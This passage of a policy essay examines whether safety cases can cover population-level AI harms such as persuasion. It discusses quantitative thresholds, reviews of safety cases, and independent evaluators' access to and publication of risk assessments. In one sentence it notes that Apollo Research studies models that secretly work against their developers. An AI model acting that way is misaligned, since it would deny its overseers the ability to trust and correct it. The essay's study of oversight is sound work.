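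Persuasion doesn't fit on the graph. Changing someone's mind isn't a harm in itself, since people do it legitimately every day. The damage also isn't proportional to the number of people affected, because 50,000 votes can decide a close election but not a landslide. Most awkwardly, supporters of the winning party may see a benefit where the losers see harm, so an authority that limited the effect on election results would need a view on how people should have voted.

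It could instead limit the model's conduct, for example by capping the share of inaccurate claims the model makes in political conversations, or the difference in how it treats matching questions from left and right. An assessor can measure both without knowing who ought to win. But a case built on these measures would show only that each conversation was fair and accurate, not how the conversations together affected opinion.

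Researchers also disagree about whether to use numbers at all. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody can yet reliably test a frontier model against a quantitative threshold, and they thought a number would imply too much rigour. Clymer and colleagues (2025) prefer an uncertain quantitative model to none, but they warn that too many cautious assumptions would make it raise false alarms. Some number seems unavoidable for population-level harm, because 5,000 separate verdicts of "acceptable" can't be added up into a total.

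### How much a safety case can be asked to do

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a comprehensive safety case for a frontier model "does not seem feasible today". Four of the seven worked at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute also warned against expecting high confidence from the safety case sketches it made that year. Both were thinking mainly of extreme capabilities, and a complete case would also have to cover population-level harms. Their doubts apply less to a narrow case about one countable harm, such as hospital admissions, because it requires far less understanding of how the model works inside.

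Other researchers object to treating a safety case as a finished document. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases assume a stable design, whereas an AI application often depends on a model that another company can update without notice. One update could therefore put all 5,000 deployers' cases out of date at once. Lee and colleagues want software to update each case automatically with new test and monitoring results, validators to check the updated case, and a registry to keep the approved versions. The registry could help with the missing step if it recorded the model behind each case, since an overseer could then find every case that depends on a given model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly argues that safety cases need attention throughout a system's life, not only before release.

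Another view is that harms to society need an instrument other than a safety case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts risks from widespread deployment in a separate category from misuse and malfunction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research goals, calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for overall safety. Neither document rejects safety cases, but if a harm depends on how a whole society uses a technology, an argument about the technology alone isn't enough to assess it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports that negotiators of the EU's Code of Practice disagreed about whether work on systemic risk should focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to other harms, which may be more likely and more immediate but whose costs providers would find harder to estimate.

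The annual assessments under the Digital Services Act don't require a platform to prove that its effects are below a threshold. This suits persuasion and loneliness, for which nobody can yet state a defensible limit. But a company can honestly report a growing harm and still have met its duty to assess it. For injuries, fraud losses and outages, a safety case is stricter, because the duty holder has to set a limit and show that the total is below it.

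### Who would review it

The value of a safety case depends on how well it is reviewed. Buhl and colleagues note that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do, and critics say they can create false confidence. The best-known warning is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The lawyer who led the inquiry proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that reviewers would look for failures. Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggest that independent experts write a risk case alongside each safety case, so that reviewers can weigh the arguments for and against the AI system's safety. For a population case, those experts could use surveys and hospital data that the provider had no reason to collect.

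In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies made a voluntary pledge in the White House accord to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic had already committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it.

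In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of what Altman had promised.

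The evaluators' methods come close to reviewing a safety case. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. But Apollo focuses on models that secretly work against their developers, and none of the published plans covers accumulated injuries or shifts in opinion. Testing may not easily extend to these harms. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that results become less certain as the scope widens from a model to a system to many interacting agents.

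An evaluator with access like an employee's could still help with population-level harm by asking which usage analyses a company had run but not published. The public might not learn the answer, though. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

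One measure under discussion would protect trade secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but under that rule none of its staff could examine both companies' usage together, as a reviewer of harm across providers would need to do.
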